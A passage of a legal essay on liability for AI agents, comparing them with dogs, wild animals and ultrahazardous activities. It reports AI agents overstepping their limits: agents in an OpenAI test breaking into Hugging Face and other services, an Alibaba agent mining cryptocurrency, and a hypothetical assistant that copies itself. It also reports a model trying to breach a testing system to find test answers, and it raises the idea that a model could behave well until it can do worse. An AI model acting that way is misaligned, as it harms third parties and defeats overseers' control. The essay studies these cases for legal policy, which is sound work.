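Darling's working animals all have owners, but an AI agent might not. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock explains a "canine agentic framework" that covers agents with and without owners. He developed it with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph. The framework rates an agent on how dangerous and how domesticated it is, which gives four types. The examples are Weinstock's.

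| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline did not want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code for an open-source project |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: an AI system that a military uses | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

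An agent's place in the grid can depend on what it has access to. Weinstock says that giving an agent money makes it much more dangerous. He also describes two ways an agent might end up without an owner. Agents may delegate to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to the person who set the original task. Or somebody may start an agent and forget about it while it keeps running, which makes it like a stray dog.

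In this grid, the wolf is "wild" because its victim has nobody to sue. The common law uses the word differently. A court would class a circus elephant as wild, but in the grid it would count as a pit bull because it has an owner.

The term "domesticated" is more problematic because Weinstock uses it to describe both an agent's connection to a responsible party and how far anyone can control it. An agent can be out of control and still have an obvious owner. Farrar treats the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents came from OpenAI, so there was a company to sue. The victim would have no defendant only under something like the Roman rule for runaway bears.

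Kaiser Fung, who writes about statistics on the blog Junk Charts, makes a similar complaint in *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026). He does not accept that the OpenAI agents were simply acting on their own, because developers wrote them and could have restrained them. He also does not accept that their thousands of layers make their behavior impossible to explain. Computer systems keep extensive logs, so AI companies can work out what happened even if outsiders cannot, though he asks what incentive the companies have to do so.

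Making the company that started the chain liable unless it could show that someone else was responsible would give it an incentive to keep good logs. This works for agents that run on a company's own computers, but much less well when a stranger downloads an open model, modifies it and leaves it running on rented servers, because the original developer then has neither the logs nor any way to stop it. Farrar reports that the creator of such a model could still be liable for knowingly sharing a malicious one, or for extreme carelessness.

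### The medieval precedent

In *Charter of the AI Forest*, Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors turn the canine grid into a legal proposal. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). The title comes from England's Charter of the Forest. According to the paper, that charter and its accompanying laws sorted canines by domesticity and danger and had a remedy for each kind.

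The history is less reliable than this suggests. Weinstock places the Charter in the twelfth century, but it dates from 1217. It required people in certain parts of the royal forest to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot. The aim seems to have been to stop dogs from chasing the king's deer, not to protect people from bites. An owner who had not complied paid a fine, which did not compensate anyone the dog had bitten.

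That makes the Charter a reasonable precedent for limiting what AI agents can do, but a poor one for compensating their victims. The common-law rules on keepers suit that purpose much better. The treatment of wolves is also a poor precedent because, according to Farrar, the medieval English tried to eliminate them, whereas Boddy and his co-authors want to bring ownerless agents into the legal system. These differences don't make the proposals bad, but thirteenth-century law gives them little support.

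### A digital collar

For agents with owners, the paper proposes a "digital collar", an identification system that states what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. Websites could do much of the enforcement. Weinstock suggests in the Harvard Gazette interview that a bank's website might refuse entry to any agent without a collar, while an online shop might let agents browse but not buy.

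Fung finds the idea intriguing but doesn't see the point of it, because the harm may already have been devastating by the time anyone looks at the collar. He also wonders whether the owners would actually be liable. The first doubt seems too strong. A number plate helps the victim find the driver after a crash, and drivers who expect to be found have a reason to be careful. The second doubt is fair, because a collar does little without a rule that makes the owner pay. The grid does not specify whether that rule should be strict liability or negligence, a choice debated in animal law for centuries.

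Collars also work only on agents that use the normal means of access. A bank can turn away an agent that tries to log in without a collar, but an agent that gets in through a security flaw bypasses that check.

AI agents are also harder to label than dogs. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances based on different models. Copying need not make labels useless. If an agent makes 1,000 copies of itself and they all carry the same label, the victim may never learn which copy did the damage but will still find the right owner. The problem is worse when agents with different owners work together and nobody can tell whose agent caused the loss. Courts would then need a rule for dividing liability among the owners.

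A collar that lists an agent's capabilities could also go out of date. An AI Frontiers article based partly on an August 2026 workshop supports IDs for agents but also proposes "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave once in use.

### Incorporating the wolves

For agents with no identifiable principal, Boddy and his co-authors propose a system of incorporation that would give each agent a legal identity. To use the open network, an incorporated agent would need assets or insurance to cover the harm it might do. The authors think wild agents might choose to incorporate because their access would otherwise be restricted. Weinstock compares this to the story that wolves domesticated themselves by waiting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough for people to feed them.

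This is close to the kind of legal entity that reminded Darling of the animal trials. A decent answer to her is that hanging the pig did nothing for the child, whereas an agent with insurance could pay the child's medical bills. A rule that makes keepers liable gives victims nothing when there is no keeper, so even a modest fund would be an improvement.

How much this would help depends on the size of the fund, as it did with the Roman *peculium*. An insurer would also have to price the agent's risk with no owner to question.

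Requiring assets also conflicts with an idea discussed in the AI Frontiers article, which is to restrict what agents can do in the financial system so that rogue agents cannot acquire large amounts of money. Under the incorporation scheme, an agent that could not get insurance would need to acquire money before it could use the open network. A regulator could reduce the conflict by requiring insurance, or by locking the assets in an account that only successful claimants could draw on.

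The owners of ordinary agents might also exploit the scheme. A company that faces unlimited liability for a risky agent could save a lot of money by cutting ties with the agent and letting it incorporate with a small insurance policy. The law could keep the company liable for agents it had released, much as German law does with animals released into the wild. But victims could enforce that rule only if they could trace the agent back to the company, so a company that wanted to abandon an agent would have a reason to hide where it came from.

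## Whether advanced AI fits the dangerous-animal rule

The canine framework leaves open whether the people behind a dangerous AI agent should be liable even if they were careful. Several legal scholars think they should, and some argue by analogy to tigers. In *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, written after a run of AI cyberattacks, Solove (2026) complained about news coverage that said AI "escaped" and "acted on its own". He points out that when a tiger mauls somebody, people blame the keeper, who is strictly liable. Congress has also banned private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos, with an exception for existing owners. AI companies, by contrast, offer their systems to almost anyone for almost any purpose and rely on guardrails they choose themselves.

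The comparison shows that the law has long held people liable for things that act on their own impulses, but not that AI systems are as dangerous as tigers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues more fully for treating the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, like keeping wild animals or blasting. In a negligence case over a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understood. A developer that took all the usual precautions would then owe nothing, even if those precautions were inadequate.

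In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act to AI agents. The user would be the agent's keeper, and would be strictly liable for it if he knew it was of a dangerous kind, such as one without safeguards. Krook admits that this reintroduces foreseeability, because the user of an agent that has never misbehaved does not know of any danger and so is not liable.

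Krook partly created this problem himself, because the Act requires knowledge only for species that are not dangerous. A rule that followed the Act exactly would therefore solve it, but someone would first have to decide which AI agents to classify as dangerous.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) supports strict liability by comparing advanced AI to abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", activities such as blasting and handling nuclear waste, rather than to dangerous animals. Porcaro argues that AI's guardrails are bound to be imperfect and that some risk to other people's computer systems will remain however careful the developer is.

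### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an advanced model with few safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Porcaro, the known loss was fairly harmless, consisting of the answers to a test of skill at exploiting security flaws. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then disclosed that the agents had breached several other services.

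The keeper is easy to identify here. OpenAI had trained the model, was running it and had set it to work, so the company was its developer, deployer and user.

It is harder to say whether the model belonged to a dangerous class. Some evidence suggests a tendency that goes beyond one system. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible test. Krook describes an Alibaba agent that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. These incidents don't show how often such behavior occurs, and none seems to have caused severe damage. A court could easily find that such systems are capable of serious harm, but it would have more trouble finding that they are likely to cause it.

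If the court treated the model as a domestic animal instead, it would have to decide whether OpenAI knew of the danger. Developers train models for cybersecurity work and know that their guardrails can fail. A court might infer knowledge from the company's tests of a model's hacking skills, as the Illinois court did from the fact that the dog was chained up. But a developer could know that a model can hack when told to without knowing that it will leave its test and hack a stranger, just as an owner could know that a horse kicks without knowing that it bites.

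The biggest obstacle to applying the rule is the kind of harm involved. The third Restatement's rule on wild animals covers physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally limited strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in the same way. *How Should AI Liability Work* cites this focus on the physical world as a general reason software developers are hard to sue. If the agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and patients had died, the strict liability rules would fit much better. To cover stolen data, a court would have to extend the existing rules or a legislature would have to write new ones.

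Porcaro calls the breach a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity. It may be a better example of negligence, because a jury does not need to understand cutting-edge research to question why a company ran such a model with few safeguards and failed to notice for days what the model had done. Strict liability would matter more if a company had used every known safeguard and its agents still escaped.

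### Which systems are the tigers?

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, points out that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. General-purpose models are harder still to classify by risk, because the same model can draft a letter or find security flaws.

A legislature could classify whole models as dangerous. This would be simple and would match animal law, which treats an elephant as dangerous even when it is only walking past a booth. But it would also make everyone who uses a powerful model to write letters strictly liable for harm it causes, as a tiger's keeper is for harm the tiger causes.

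Classifying uses would avoid this, and would suit the law on abnormally dangerous activities, which looks at what the defendant was doing. But this approach fails when an AI agent turns a harmless task into a dangerous one. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, gives an invented example in which a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection, a use about as innocent as it could be. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network.

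The better test is probably what a system could do with the tools and access it has. An agent with hacking skills and an open internet connection would count as dangerous even if its owner used it for a harmless purpose, but the same model would not if it could only produce text for someone to read. Any threshold would be rough and would need regular revision, but courts are used to rough categories from classifying animals such as camels and zebras.

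### Copies, new versions and safety tests

When a dog bites someone, its owner learns that this particular dog may be dangerous. Two copies of an AI model are far more alike than two dogs from the same litter, so one copy's misconduct should put the developer on notice about all of them, at least when they run with similar instructions and tools.

It is less clear whether a new version still has the dangerous tendency, because the developer may have retrained it to remove that tendency. The developer has the test results and the victim does not, so it seems fair to assume that the tendency remains unless the developer can show otherwise.

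An AI's misconduct in a test before release should count too, much as the dog's snarling at the window could in *Flanders v Goodfellow*. Developers may test less if the results can be used against them in court. Holding them to what they had reason to know reduces this risk, because a company could not protect itself by skipping tests that its competitors run. The wild-animal rule removes the risk, since the company would be liable regardless of what it knew, and testing would help it avoid accidents without adding to its liability.

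The knowledge requirement may protect companies less than it appears. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Ordinary users, however, never see the developer's test results. If the user is the only keeper, as in Krook's version of the Animals Act, the user's ignorance could leave the victim without compensation.

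### Who is the keeper?

The developer trains the model and builds its safeguards, the deployer decides what tools it gets, and the user chooses the task. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. This is good for victims, but a user such as the homeowner with slow internet might have to pay for an entire loss that only the host could have prevented. It would be fairer to hold the companies that train and run the system liable by default, and to hold users liable when they remove its safeguards or direct it to do harm.

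Even then, somebody has to find out whose agent it was. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's story, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. One that approved part of the plan gave a version number that nobody recognised.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each act of an AI system to a person, from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart so that courts can penalise the right one. A rule that makes the keeper liable needs only thin identification. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want both, because they expect agents to do many things that their owners cannot supervise.

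Krook explains that penalising an agent directly is awkward. If a platform bans one copy, the user can start again in a new chat. Banning the whole model also punishes every copy that did nothing wrong.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. Every act on the company's behalf would need a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners. Damages would come out of money and computing power that the agents need for their own goals, which would give them a reason to avoid causing harm. Like the digital collar, the certificate would help more with contracts than with break-ins. The owners would be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, which is much closer to negligence than to strict liability for dangerous animals.

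Some agents may have no identifiable keeper. Krook quotes Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of forgotten agents to "space junk", satellites that people launched and then ignored. He adds that agents can already hire people online to run errands, and that if the user is anonymous, the police may be able to identify only those people. Some of them will not have known what they were helping with. Making them pay because they are easy to find would be a poor substitute for holding a keeper liable.

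### Can something be abnormally dangerous if everyone uses it?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not apply to activities in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. Weil describes the dangerous activity as creating powerful systems that we do not understand, which only a few companies do. Even under that description, the activity may count as common. The third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where a single company does it, because the wires run to most buildings.

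A narrower description would be more convincing, because many people use chatbots but few run agents that can break into computer systems. As more people run such agents, however, the exception could come to cover them just when they are doing the most harm.

The wild-animal rule has a similar weakness, because it stops applying to a species once people have generally domesticated it. Domestication takes many generations and usually makes an animal safer to live with, whereas AI can become common within a few years simply because it is useful.

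### When the harm is larger than the company

A tiger can kill a few people, and its keeper or an insurer may be able to pay the damages. An AI system might cause far more harm than its developer could pay for. Suppose a company worth 10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing 100 billion in harm. The company can lose at most 10 billion, so its own expected loss is only 10 million. It would not spend 40 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent 100 million in expected harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the company would go bankrupt under either strict liability or negligence.

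Weil's answer is to make companies pay for near misses. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose that in the example a near miss has a 1-in-100 chance, ten times that of the catastrophe. A punitive award of 9 billion would then add 90 million to the company's expected loss, bringing it to the full 100 million. But if near misses were only as likely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be 90 billion, which the company could not pay.

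Weil accepts that his proposal depends on warnings being much more common than disasters, and that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something worse. American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be valid. That limit would rule out an award in the billions for a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

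Insurance could help if insurers charged risky developers more. However, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing, which Solove quotes, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, proposes umbrella insurance like that of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Weil objects that the Act caps what nuclear operators owe. A cap may make sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it gives a company no reason to reduce the risk of damage above the cap. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

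The threat of damages is therefore too weak on its own to control the largest risks, and governments would have to restrict the activity directly. Congress has restricted the keeping of tigers, which pose a far smaller danger.

### Would ordinary tort law be enough?

Henderson thinks strict liability for all AI harm would be a mistake. He points to the differences between treadmills and demolition robots, and argues that negligence and product liability are flexible and have a long record of dealing with new technologies. Where AI could cause a catastrophe, he would prefer legislation specific to that field. He also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else.

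These are good arguments against a rule for all AI, but weaker ones against a rule for the few systems that can do severe harm. The common law has a separate rule for wild animals because they pose an unusual danger to other people. A rule for AI would need a similar justification, and would have to be based on what a system can do, not merely on its being AI.

The Hugging Face breach gives Henderson some support, because negligence law seems able to deal with a company that used few safeguards. Product liability is less useful in that case, since the harm came from OpenAI's own testing, not a product it had sold. Neither helps the victim much when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and no one can prove a defect in its product.

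How much this gap matters depends partly on what regulators do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks developers understand their systems better than regulators do and that making them pay is the best way to get them to use that knowledge.

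### The law at the end of 2026

Courts and legislators have begun to make companies legally responsible for their AI systems without relying on the rules for dangerous animals. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own expression.

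California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It does not create strict liability. The victim still has to prove negligence or another basis for the claim, and the defendant keeps its other defences. A defendant sued for negligence can therefore still argue that it took reasonable care, which is no defence for the keeper of the tiger in Solove's analogy.

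The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, might go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. In that form, it would come close to a keeper rule for developers, and it could apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face without a dispute over whether the model was more like a wild animal or a domestic one. But the bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.
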